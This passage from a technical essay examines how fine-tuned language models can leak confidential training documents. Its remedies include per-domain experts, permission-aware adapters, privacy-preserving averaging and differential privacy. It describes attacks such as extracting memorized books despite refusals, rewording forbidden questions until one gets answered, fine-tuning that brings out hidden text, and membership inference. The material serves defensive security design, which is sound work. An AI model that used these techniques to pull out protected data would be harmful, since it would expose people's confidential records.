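| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered at most 10%. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than what its weights contain.

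A famous novel appears in many places on the web, in whole or in part, while a payroll file may appear in a training set only once, so the results don't indicate how often a company's own documents would come out. They are more informative about safeguards. If a company gives Ben a model trained on the memo and relies on refusals to protect the memo, the company is using the kind of protection that failed for several of these books. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may have better safeguards, but improving refusals doesn't remove memorized text from the weights.

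### The dispute over fine-tuning

Further training might also bring out text that a model does not normally output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on artificial stories had much less effect, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real books reactivates what the model memorized in its original training.

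Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, published in September, agrees that fine-tuning can reveal earlier memorization and that the longest stretches are genuine extractions. The dispute is about the figure of 85–90%, and Cooper has three main objections:

- A word of the book counts as reproduced if it belongs to any match of at least five words. The models wrote 100 versions of each passage, so the search for matches covered about 100 times as much text as the book contains.
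- The summaries were about half as long as the passages and gave the names and events in order. A model could have rebuilt short phrases from them without having memorized anything. Liu and colleagues removed only matches that repeated five or more consecutive words of the prompt.
- Liu and colleagues did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorization.

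Some of the paper's results support these objections. For 24 of 243 book-model pairs, the reported share was between 20% and 51%, although no single output had a match longer than 20 words with its passage. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on artificial stories, although Liu and colleagues describe the results in that condition as near zero.

A November 2026 revision of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measures chance matches. Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with text that the fine-tuned models had written for other, unrelated books. On average, 11.1% of a book's words counted as reproduced, compared with 35.2% when the models had written for the right book. Chance would therefore explain only about a third of the result, which partly answers the objection about short matches. The comparison doesn't answer the objection about the summaries, because a summary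 of a different book can't supply phrases from this one. Liu and colleagues also found that the similarity between a summary and its passage hardly predicts the longest match in the output, but Cooper's objection concerns the short matches, which this analysis leaves out. A test on books published after the models' training would still be the best way to settle the question.

For labels, the exact percentage matters less than the long stretches, which both sides accept. The revised paper also reports that the original Llama 3.1 405B reproduced stretches of up to 2,680 words. Training it to follow instructions cut the share of reproduced words from as much as 92% to between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning on books raised it again to between 50% and 80%. These percentages have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but a model could not produce 2,680 consecutive words of a novel from a summary,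 so it had evidently memorized the text. Instruction training seems to have hidden much of that text rather than removed it. A company that tests only the finished assistant could therefore greatly underestimate what someone with permission to fine-tune it could recover.

### How much fits into the weights

Capacity measurements estimate the most a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which contain no grammar or facts to learn. A model that predicts such a sequence better than chance must have stored information about that sequence.

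The amount follows from the probability that the model gives to the sequence. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048 carries 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives the sequence a probability P, it has stored

max(0, 704 + log₂ P) bits

The number of stored bits ranges from zero for an untrained guess (P = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴) to 704 for a model that has stored the sequence perfectly (P = 1). As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total across all sequences rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, which they found to be about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

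Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got a similar figure of 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a small model. On the same model, adapters made with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their size and which parts of the model they modified.

Other experiments give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorize random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge. Capacity evidently depends on what the model has to store and how long it trains, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply in every case.

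At a rough estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold about 3 gigabytes. The text used to train such a model often takes up more than 10 terabytes, so the model can't have memorized most of it word for word.

A company's fine-tuning data is much smaller. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model of this size has 40 million parameters and could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Suppose the company fine-tunes it on 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Even if every token were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the documents would contain only 1,000,000 × 16.6 = 16.6 million bits. The adapter could hold nearly five times that, so capacity alone gives no reason to relax the label.

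### Models fine-tuned on small datasets

A model with enough capacity to store every training document doesn't necessarily memorize them all. To measure how much a model memorizes during ordinary fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes over 2,000 examples. The examples were questions about invented personnel records. Among them, they planted questions whose answers were random numbers that appeared nowhere else, so the model could answer them only from memory.

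An eight-digit number carries about 26.4 bits. The table shows how many of these bits the adapter stored on average. The last column converts each average into the probability of writing the correct number in one attempt:

| Times the number appeared in the data | Bits stored | Probability in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never (blind guess) | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| Once | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
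| 4 times | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 times | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

Company data often repeats the same information. An employee's identification number might appear in twelve monthly payroll files, and removing duplicate documents wouldn't eliminate these repeats, because the files differ in other respects.

The row for a single appearance matters for labels. An extraction test would almost certainly fail, since the correct number comes up once in about four million attempts, but the model still gives it about 23 times the probability of a blind guess. Suppose Ben has narrowed an identification number down to eight candidates, and the model gives each of the other seven the probability of a blind guess. The correct number then has 23/30, or 77%, of the eight candidates' total probability. If Ben trusts these proportions, his chance of picking it rises from 12.5% to 77%.

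The training method also greatly affects how much of the training data a model stores. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the correct answer directly. Tan and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces the correct ones. By their measure, the model trained with GRPO stored none of the planted numbers. It never wrote the correct eight-digit number by chance, so training had nothing to reinforce. It did write a few of the planted two-digit codes, and the probability of those codes rose slightly, but it stayed below that of a blind guess, which their measure counts as zero. Even this small rise is an effect of the training data, which noninterference would forbid.

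In a separate test on addition problems, ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO reached about the same accuracy, but fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while GRPO stored about 57. The adapter could have held more than four million bits at 2 bits per parameter, but even 193 bits are enough to store nine salaries.

These experiments used one small model and invented data, and they measured stored bits rather than the success of an attack. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), attacks on fine-tuned models often assume that the attacker has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. One method uses the difference between the two to pick out likely training texts from a large collection. The assumption is realistic for adapters, because Ben has both sets of weights if the original model is public and he gets a copy of the company's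 adapter.

Tests that look for copied text also miss information that the model expresses in other words. Mireshghallah (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization*, argued that researchers focus too much on word-for-word memorization of the original training data, and that memorization of fine-tuning data in other forms can be a bigger problem. The argument is convincing for a company's documents, because comparing 50-token passages would not detect a leak like the advice to take holidays before March.

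### Extraction tests as evidence about labels

A label that includes Ben implies that no question he asks the model will reveal data he may not read. A single successful extraction refutes it, provided that the tester has ruled out other explanations. For example, if Ben can get a passage of the merger memo out of the model, the label {Ann, Ben} is wrong. The same extraction doesn't refute {Ann, Carol}, because Carol may read the memo. Refuting that label would require recovering something from the payroll file.

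A company can rule out other explanations more easily than outside researchers can. If the model's answer to a question about likely mergers includes Birch, the name may have come from public news. To check, the company can fine-tune a second model on the same data without the memo and compare the answers. With a small adapter, this may take very little compute. Because training involves chance, the company should train a few models with the memo and a few without it before drawing conclusions.

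A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Cooper and colleagues state that a text can fail their test and still be in the weights, because another prompt or scoring method might have revealed it. Their method limits how often testers wrongly claim memorization, but not how often they miss it.

Even a large test can miss rare leaks. Suppose the company asks the model 3,000 randomly chosen staff questions and finds no leak. If one question in 1,000 caused a leak, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just below that, staff who ask 50,000 questions a month would still cause nearly 50 leaks. This estimate also only holds if future questions resemble the ones in the test. Ben can choose questions that nobody thought of testing, and he doesn't need to ask the model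 anything if he has the weights.

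## Separate parameters for each security domain

A company can train separate weights on each security domain so that its confidential documents never affect the weights Ben uses. It then doesn't need extraction tests. Each set of weights has an exact label, and the system can choose which sets to switch on for each question.

### One model per access policy

The simplest version is to fine-tune a separate copy of a public model for each access policy. As before, D_U is the set of documents that every member of the group U may read. If θ(D_U) stands for the weights trained on those documents alone, the answer to a query x is

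f(x, D, U) = g_θ(D_U)(x)

Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this satisfies noninterference, as filtered retrieval does, because the answer depends on no documents outside D_U.

Suppose the handbook, the payroll file and the merger memo are each a security domain. The company then needs four models. Ann's model is trained on all three, Ben's on the handbook and payroll file, and Carol's on the handbook and memo. The fourth is trained only on the handbook and generates anything that Ben and Carol will both read.

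Four models are manageable, but m domains can require up to 2ᵐ models, which soon becomes impractical as m grows. A real company has far fewer than 2ᵐ access policies, but it would still train on most documents many times. Even in the four-model example, a new edition of the handbook means retraining all four models.

### One expert per domain

Tiwari and colleagues need only m sets of weights. They freeze a public language model and train a small module, called an expert, on each domain. Each expert consists of adapters inserted into every layer of the model. They also tried retraining all the weights or about half of the layers, but adapters had the fewest weights to train and were at most 0.1% less accurate than the best alternative.

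The payroll expert depends only on public data and the payroll file, so its label is {Ann, Ben}. The memo expert has the label {Ann, Carol}. If someone edits the memo, the company retrains only the memo expert. If Ben loses access to the payroll file, the system can stop using the payroll expert for him without any retraining.

The system still has to choose which of the permitted experts to use for each question, and then combine their outputs. Either step can leak information about the other domains.

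### Why a learned router leaks

Many large language models already use a design called a mixture of experts. A small network called the router scores each expert on the current text, and the model uses the highest-scoring experts. Developers normally train the router and the experts together on all the data. If a company trained its model this way and then blocked Ben from the memo expert, the memo could still affect his answers.

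Suppose the router reads a sentence about Birch from the memo during training. Each expert's weight in the answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Training raises the memo expert's score on this sentence and lowers each of the others by its current weight times the step size, which is 1 here:

| | Handbook expert | Payroll expert | Memo expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
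| Weight before | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Score after one step | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.79 |

When Ben asks about Birch, the system leaves out the memo expert and divides the weight between the other two. The handbook expert would get e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 73% of the weight without the training step, but it gets 65% after the step. The memo has changed Ben's answer even though its expert is switched off, much as hidden documents changed the word counts in a shared search index. Tiwari and colleagues therefore rule out any router trained on all the domains.

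### Choosing and combining permitted experts

They propose three other ways to choose experts. In the first, the user names the text's domain, and the system picks the permitted experts that best predict text from that domain, based on earlier measurements of every expert on sample text from every domain. The table of measurements covers all domains, but each entry depends on only two domains, so the system can safely read the entries for permitted domains and ignore the rest.

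The second method works when nobody names a domain. An embedding model turns part of the user's text into a vector v and represents each domain by the average vector vₙ of its training data. The score of a permitted domain n is

score(n) = cos(v, vₙ) + λSₙ

The first term measures how similar the text is to the domain. Sₙ is the domain's share of the training data. The score includes it because experts trained on more data are often better, and λ sets how much it counts. The share is calculated over the permitted domains only, so the size of a hidden domain has no effect.

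The third method saves time by sorting the domains into clusters and searching only the nearest one. Tiwari and colleagues state that this method satisfies noninterference, but it has a leak because they form the clusters from all the domains, even though they calculate each cluster's center from permitted domains alone. Suppose each vector is a single number, and Ben may use domains at 1, 5 and 8. With two clusters, 1 is on its own and 5 and 8 are together. Ben's text is at 6, which is nearer to the second center (6.5) than to the first (1), so the system searches the second cluster and picks the expert at 5. If the company adds a hidden domain at 12, the clusters become {1, 5} and {8, 12}. The centers of Ben's own domains are now 3 and 8, and his text is nearer to 8, so the system picks the expert at 8 instead. A company can avoid this leak by using the second method, which causes no noticeable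 delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

Once the system has chosen its experts, it averages their predictions for the next token. An expert counts for more if it predicted the text so far well:

weight of expert j = Pⱼ(text so far) / Σᵢ Pᵢ(text so far)

If the handbook expert gave the text so far four times the probability that the payroll expert did, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The sum includes only the chosen experts, so no hidden domain affects the result.

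This design also lets Ann write her holiday note to all staff. She can ask the system to answer under the policy that all three employees share, which allows only the handbook expert. It would be less safe to let the system choose among all of Ann's experts and relax the label whenever it chose only the handbook expert, because the choice itself could reveal something about the memo, as with λ-similar labels.

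### Results on older, small models

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, using 50 Reddit forums as domains, and on OPT, using 79 code repositories. When a user could access every domain, perplexity was 38% lower than the public model's on the Reddit text and 44% to 62% lower on code, depending on the programming language. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, which ignores permissions, lowered perplexity by about 48% on the Reddit text and 75% on code. Separating the domains therefore preserved most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

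When the user had access to only one randomly chosen forum, the improvement on Reddit text was just 11.5%, since one forum is rarely relevant to text from another. When the user had access to many forums, the system did well even on text from a forum they couldn't access, because experts trained on related forums made up for most of the loss.

The separation added at most 1.9% to the time to generate text and 13% to the memory used on each processor. These figures assume that three experts run at once on three graphics processors. Merging the experts' weights into one model would avoid the extra processors, but it lowered perplexity on the Reddit text by only 29%. In the accuracy tests, the system by default read 10,000 tokens of the user's text before choosing experts, but in the speed tests it read 100. Some forums took about 8,000 tokens to identify, so the choice of experts would often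 be worse for a short question.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022. A modern public model already predicts ordinary text and code much better than either, so the percentages could be quite different today. The noninterference argument doesn't depend on the model's size.

### Personal models compared with retrieval

Retrieval also uses only permitted documents, so a company may wonder whether it needs experts at all. Wutschitz and colleagues compared the two approaches on scientific articles, treating each author as a user who may read only their own articles. GPT-3 read the first part of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The table gives the perplexities for 50 abstracts from each collection when the model read the first quarter:

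| Method | Elsevier journal articles | Preprints | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-3, no private data | 10.2 | 11.8 | Yes |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | 9.97 | 13.5 | No |
| A personal model for each group of authors | 8.39 | 10.3 | Yes |
| Retrieval from the authors' articles | 7.77 | 8.00 | Yes |

Fine-tuning one model on all the data sacrificed confidentiality for almost no improvement, and on preprints that model did worse than the public one. Personal models did clearly better, and retrieval did better still. On the journal articles, however, retrieval was barely ahead (8.42 against 8.50, where lower is better) when the model was given only the first tenth of the abstract.

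The comparison favors retrieval, because the permitted articles included the one whose abstract the model had to predict. Retrieval helped less with that article removed, but on the full test set it still had a lower perplexity than the public model, at 9.50 against 10.5 on journal articles and 10.4 against 12.1 on preprints.

The test also used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and only one fine-tuning method. Newer models can read much longer contexts, which probably helps retrieval. Tiwari and colleagues argue that retrieval is good for specific questions, while fine-tuning is better for learning a writing style, a specialized vocabulary or patterns spread over a lot of data. Retrieval is clearly the better choice for three documents, but experts make more sense for something like a large private code base.

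### FlexOlmo: combining experts from different owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, applied the idea to a much larger model. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts in which each data owner trains an expert locally and never shares the data. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then does the following:

1. The owner makes a model with two experts, both copied from the public one. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers. The owner trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
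2. The owner also trains one row of the router, which is a vector rᵢ that represents the private data. It starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and training adjusts it while the public expert's row stays fixed.
3. The owner hands over the new expert and its row. Whoever assembles the final model stacks the rows to form the router.

For each token with internal vector x, the router scores expert i by rᵢ · x, and the model uses the four highest-scoring experts. The experts work together without joint training because every owner trains against the same frozen public model. In a test with four experts, training this way raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7, compared with 36.9 for the public model.

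This router avoids the leak of a jointly trained one. The memo expert and the router's row for the memo depend only on the memo and public data, so deleting both leaves the model the company would have had if the memo's owner had never taken part. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from their model, it became worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

An optional last step weakens the guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to pick public texts that resemble its private data, and the assembler uses these texts to adjust all the router's rows together. The choice of texts depends on the private data, as it did when a program selected news articles about Birch by comparing them with the company's files. Because the rows change together, one owner's choice can affect the rows of all the others, and deleting that owner's expert afterwards doesn't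 undo this. The step raised the full model's average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a company that wants exact labels can skip it without losing much.

The full model has eight experts, including the public one, and uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks with seven collections standing in for private data, such as code, news and academic papers. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. But the average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%. Much of that comes from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and programming, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. Without these two categories, the gain is about 12%.

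The four-expert version of FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore lowers quality by a fairly small amount, at least for these collections.

### What someone can extract from a shared expert

An owner who hands over an expert also hands over whatever the expert has memorized. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. They counted a document as extracted if at least one of ten attempts produced a continuation at least 90% similar to the original:

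| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the collection | 0.1% |
| Model trained on the collection by itself | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1% rate is a baseline for predictable text, serving the same purpose as the passages written after a model's training date in the tests by Cooper and colleagues. The other rates are low but correspond to about 160 and 70 documents in this sample. Shi and colleagues expected the mathematics collection to be the easiest to extract from because it is the smallest and the expert was trained on it three times. A company's payroll data would be far smaller and more repetitive, so these rates are weak evidence of how safe that data would be.

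Extracting documents from an active expert doesn't break the labels, because the expert has the same label as its documents. Carol may use the memo expert and read the memo, so she gains nothing by extracting the memo from the expert. Confidential data can leak if someone outside the reader set gets the weights. If the company gives Ben the whole model and asks him to leave the memo expert switched off, he can still switch it on. The company has to keep that expert on a server or delete it from Ben's copy. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend that owners train their experts with differential privacy.

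### PermLLM and its audit

Most companies will find adapters more practical than experts with billions of weights. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, train a LoRA adapter for each domain and compare three ways to serve a user who may access several:

- Activate switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs inside the model.
- Merge combines the weights of the permitted adapters into one new adapter.
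- Union trains a new adapter on the combined data of the permitted domains.

Union worked best, but it needs an adapter for every combination of domains in use. The number of adapters can therefore reach 2ᵐ, as the number of models could before, though adapters take fewer resources than full models. Activate failed badly with more than two domains because the adapters interfered with one another. Merge did better, but it also got worse with each added domain.

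Jayaraman and colleagues prove that PermLLM, as they call their design, uses only permitted adapters. To check that an actual system does so, they propose a measure called access advantage. An auditor asks questions about a set of domains S, first as a user who may access S and then as one who may access only a set T that has no domains in common with S. The access advantage is the average difference between the scores:

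advantage = average of [score with access to S − score with access to T]

One version, the utility gap, uses answer quality as the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions divided into ten domains, the gap in accuracy for a Llama model with access to two domains was 0.59 with Union, 0.20 with Activate and 0.18 with Merge. On medical questions that the researchers had divided into artificial domains, the gap was close to zero because the domains were so similar that any adapter did about equally well on all of them.

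The other version uses membership inference, in which the auditor tries to tell the active domain's training data from another domain's by how well the model predicts each. The attacks separated the two almost perfectly on most of the datasets. The strongest attack did so even on the medical questions, where the answers themselves showed no difference.

Both versions can detect a system that has loaded the wrong adapter, but neither can show that no information leaks. Jayaraman and colleagues consider an accuracy gap above 0.2 sufficient evidence that access control works. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions about the payroll file correctly for Ben and 40% for Carol. The gap is 0.5, so the system passes. But if a model never trained on the payroll file would get only 10% right, Carol is learning a good deal from the file. To find this leak, the auditor has to compare Carol's answers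 with those of a model trained without the payroll file, as the definition of noninterference requires.

### Choosing among many adapters

A system with hundreds of adapters can't use every one the user is allowed to access. *AC-LoRA* stores each adapter with an embedding of its training documents and selects among the permitted adapters by how similar their embeddings are to the question. These embeddings, like those in a search index, need the same labels as the documents.

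*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) chooses an adapter by how strongly each one responds to the input, instead of using document embeddings. An adapter tends to respond more strongly to text that resembles its training data. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a layer's original weights, so its response to an input x is BAx. SEQR picks the adapter whose response has the greatest length, ‖BAx‖.

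Computing this length for every adapter is slow, so *SEQR* uses two shortcuts. All the adapters share the same matrix A, which is random and stays frozen, so it contains no information about anyone's documents. Each B is split in advance into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R. Multiplying by Q doesn't change the length of a vector, so

‖BAx‖ = ‖QRAx‖ = ‖RAx‖

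The system therefore needs only the small matrices R to compare the adapters. With 1,000 adapters of a typical size, the comparison takes about 64,000 operations per layer instead of 66 million. Sharing A had almost no effect on accuracy in tests on ten tasks. However, it made some adapters respond more strongly than others to every input, which Fleshman and Van Durme corrected by scaling each adapter's response using that adapter's training data.

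Each score depends on the input and a single adapter, so a system that scores only Ben's permitted adapters uses no information from the others. Fleshman and Van Durme designed the method this way because a router trained on data from several protected domains could leak information about them.

### DOMBA: two models that check each other

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, allow some mixing of domains. They train two models, each on documents with many different access levels, and combine their predictions with an average that stays close to the smaller value. One such average is the harmonic mean:

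h(p, q) = 2pq / (p + q)

The harmonic mean of two probabilities is never more than twice the smaller one. Suppose one model was trained on the payroll file and the other on the merger memo. When asked which company the firm will buy, the memo model gives "Birch" a probability of 0.5, and the payroll model gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.25, but the harmonic mean is about 0.002. The system computes this mean for every token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Words that are likely under both models, such as those in common phrases and general business vocabulary, remain likely. Segal and colleagues report that the combined model is about as useful as one without protection.

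The method works only if the two models don't share secrets. If the payroll file has a comment that salaries are frozen until the Birch merger closes, both models may learn the name "Birch", and averaging no longer hides it. *DOMBA* describes the condition using a graph in which each access level is a point and a line joins any two levels that share sensitive information. A company can divide its data safely between the models only if the graph consists of separate pieces, none of them too large.

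Even then, the method limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose both models give each of the other seven companies a probability of 0.001. "Birch" is then twice as likely as any other name, so it has 2/9 of the total for the eight names, or 22%, up from the 12.5% Ben would have started with. The gap would be wider if training on the memo had also made the other names less likely. Under the join rule, the combined model would still have the label {Ann}, so letting Ben use it would be a declassification, although the leak would be limited.

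### Models that refuse by role

Another approach is to train one model on everything and teach it whom to answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about databases, each labeled with the user's role. In about half the examples, the role had permission and the correct output was a database query. In the rest, the correct output was "Access Denied".

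Other methods make the access decision in different places. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to work out the user's permissions in its reasoning. *Permit* (2026) uses the user's permissions to change the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* trains a model to answer only when the prompt contains the right secret key, and scrambles the model's internal state when the key is wrong or missing.

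All of these are convenient, because one model serves everyone and permissions can be as fine as the training examples make them. But the same weights that refuse Ben's question about the merger have to answer Carol's. In the notation used for fine-tuning, the system computes

answer = g_θ(D)(x, role)

The weights θ(D) depend on every document, and the role is only another input. The weights therefore still have the label {Ann}, and training does not guarantee that Ben's answers are independent of the memo.

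A low error rate doesn't change this. If a model wrongly answers one forbidden question in 100 and its errors are independent, someone who rewords a question 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting an answer. Someone who looks for weak points may need far fewer attempts. Refusals failed to stop researchers from extracting most of a novel from some commercial models. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. Jayaraman and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model what each user may know and found it ineffective.

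*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for steering a shared model because restricted knowledge is so entangled with general ability that separating the two would damage the model. This is plausible for a model that has already trained on everything, but less convincing for a company that has not yet started training. FlexOlmo and the experts of Tiwari and colleagues never mix the data, and they still do much better than a public model.

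Some systems combine separate adapters with keys. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, in which a valid key in the prompt determines which adapter answers. LOCKET doesn't control what that adapter has learned, so a stolen key gives full access to that adapter until the company replaces the key.

Role-based refusal is reasonable when a separate mechanism controls access to the data. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, for example, the model writes a query, but the records are in a database that can check the user's permissions before running it. The refusal then saves the user a failed attempt, and a mistake by the model reveals little. Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2025) state that guardrails are not legally sufficient where the law requires guaranteed protection, as in finance, healthcare and national security.

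### Overlapping permissions, small domains and combined knowledge

Separate weights work best when a company has a few large domains and each document clearly belongs to one of them. Real permissions are messier, and every distinct set of readers needs its own domain, so sharing a folder with one more person creates a new domain. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that PermLLM doesn't handle deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps, or more than a handful of domains.

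Removing a user's access to a whole domain is easy, but moving a single document is not. If the company decides that Ben may no longer read one of 1,000 payroll documents, it has to retrain the payroll expert without that document and put the document in another domain. Until then, Ben can't safely use the payroll expert at all.

Many domains are also too small to train on. If a company has 10,000 project folders with different access lists, most of the experts would be trained on only a few dozen documents each. They would learn little of general use, although they might memorize a good deal. The company could train one expert on several small folders, but only people with access to all of those folders could use it. Storage is less of a problem. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes up about 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 10,000 of them would need about 800 gigabytes.

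The last problem is that some knowledge isn't in any single domain. The small model with two weights learned m − p, the difference between a number in the memo and one in the payroll file, because it trained on both documents. An expert trained on only one of them can't learn it. Averaging the experts' predictions doesn't help either, because if one expert predicts "4" and the other "6", the average makes those two answers likely, but not the correct difference, "2".

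Sometimes the model can get around this by working in steps. It might write down the 4 using the payroll expert and the 6 using the memo expert, then subtract one from the other. FlexOlmo also shows some benefit from combining experts. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the full model scored 60.4, compared with 55.9 for the public model and 56.5 for the best single expert. Neither working in steps nor combining experts helps much if the answer depends on noticing a pattern across thousands of documents in different domains. To find such patterns, the company has to train a model on the domains together, and only people who are allowed to read all of them can use that model.

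## Lowering a trained model's label, and deleting data after training

A company that trains one model on all its documents can still offer the model to more people if it can limit how much the model reveals about each document. Differential privacy defines such a limit mathematically. Releasing a model trained this way is still a declassification, but the owner knows in advance the most the model can reveal about any single document.

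### A limit on the effect of one document

Call two collections D and D′ neighbors if they differ in one document. A training method M, which involves chance, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every pair of neighbors and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one document can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The allowance covers rare outcomes that are possible with only one of the two collections. *Airavat* gives the example of a program that lists the most common words in a collection. If a strange word appears in only one document, the program might have a tiny chance of listing the word when that document is included and no chance when it isn't. Zero multiplied by e^ε is still zero, so δ is needed to allow for that tiny chance.

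Suppose the merger memo is the only document that names the company to be bought, and Ben considers eight companies equally likely. Each name would give a different version of the memo, so the eight possible collections are all neighbors. Leaving δ aside, anything Ben sees is at most e^ε times as likely with the true name as with any other. His probability for the true name can therefore rise from 12.5% to at most e^ε / (e^ε + 7):

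| ε | e^ε | Ben's highest possible probability for the true name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 51% |
| 5 | 148 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.8% |

Wutschitz and colleagues write that in theory only values up to 1 could be considered meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have made actual attacks less successful.

The limit applies to the weights and to anything computed from them, so Ben can download the model, compress it and ask it any number of questions without exceeding the limit. A less restrictive label for queries needs this kind of argument. But *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate releases add up. If the company trains a new model on the same documents every month with ε = 0.5, the simple sum after a year is ε = 6.

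### Differential privacy as a declassification rule

Airavat (2010) ran other people's analysis programs on confidential data and gave each result the labels of all its inputs. A data owner could set a flag that allowed Airavat to remove the owner's label, but only if the computation was differentially private. The owner also chose ε, δ and a total privacy budget.

Roy and colleagues designed Airavat to run untrusted analysis programs. A malicious program could report a million orders if a certain customer was in the data and none otherwise. Airavat therefore required each program to declare the range of its outputs, kept its outputs within that range, and added enough random noise to hide the largest change that one record could cause. Programs took up to 32% longer on Airavat than on an ordinary system.

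The same rule works for a trained model. If the owners of the payroll file and the memo both accept the chosen ε and δ, the company can change the label of a model trained on all three documents from {Ann} to {Ann, Ben, Carol}. The owners have to decide which ε is acceptable, since the mathematics doesn't determine it, and they can't take the weights back once someone has a copy.

### Clipping and noise

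The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training in two places. For each training example i in a batch B, the program computes the gradient gᵢ, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example. It then does the following:

1. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, which gives g̃ᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C).
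2. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each weight's total, and divides by the batch size.
3. It moves the weights by this noisy average times the step size, as in ordinary training.

In the earlier two-weight model, let the payroll number p be 4 and the memo's number m be 6. With both weights at zero, the payroll gradient is (−4, 0) and the memo's is (−6, −6). Clipping them to length 1 gives (−1, 0) and (−0.71, −0.71). The memo's clipped gradient would be the same if m were 600, so an extreme number can't increase the memo's influence. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the memo contributed at all.

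With only two documents, noise strong enough to hide the memo would also hide the payroll file. The method works best with large batches, because the useful parts of many gradients add up while the noise stays the same.

### When ε and δ are zero

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, observe that differential privacy with ε = 0 is identical to noninterference. With ε = δ = 0, the definition becomes

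Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

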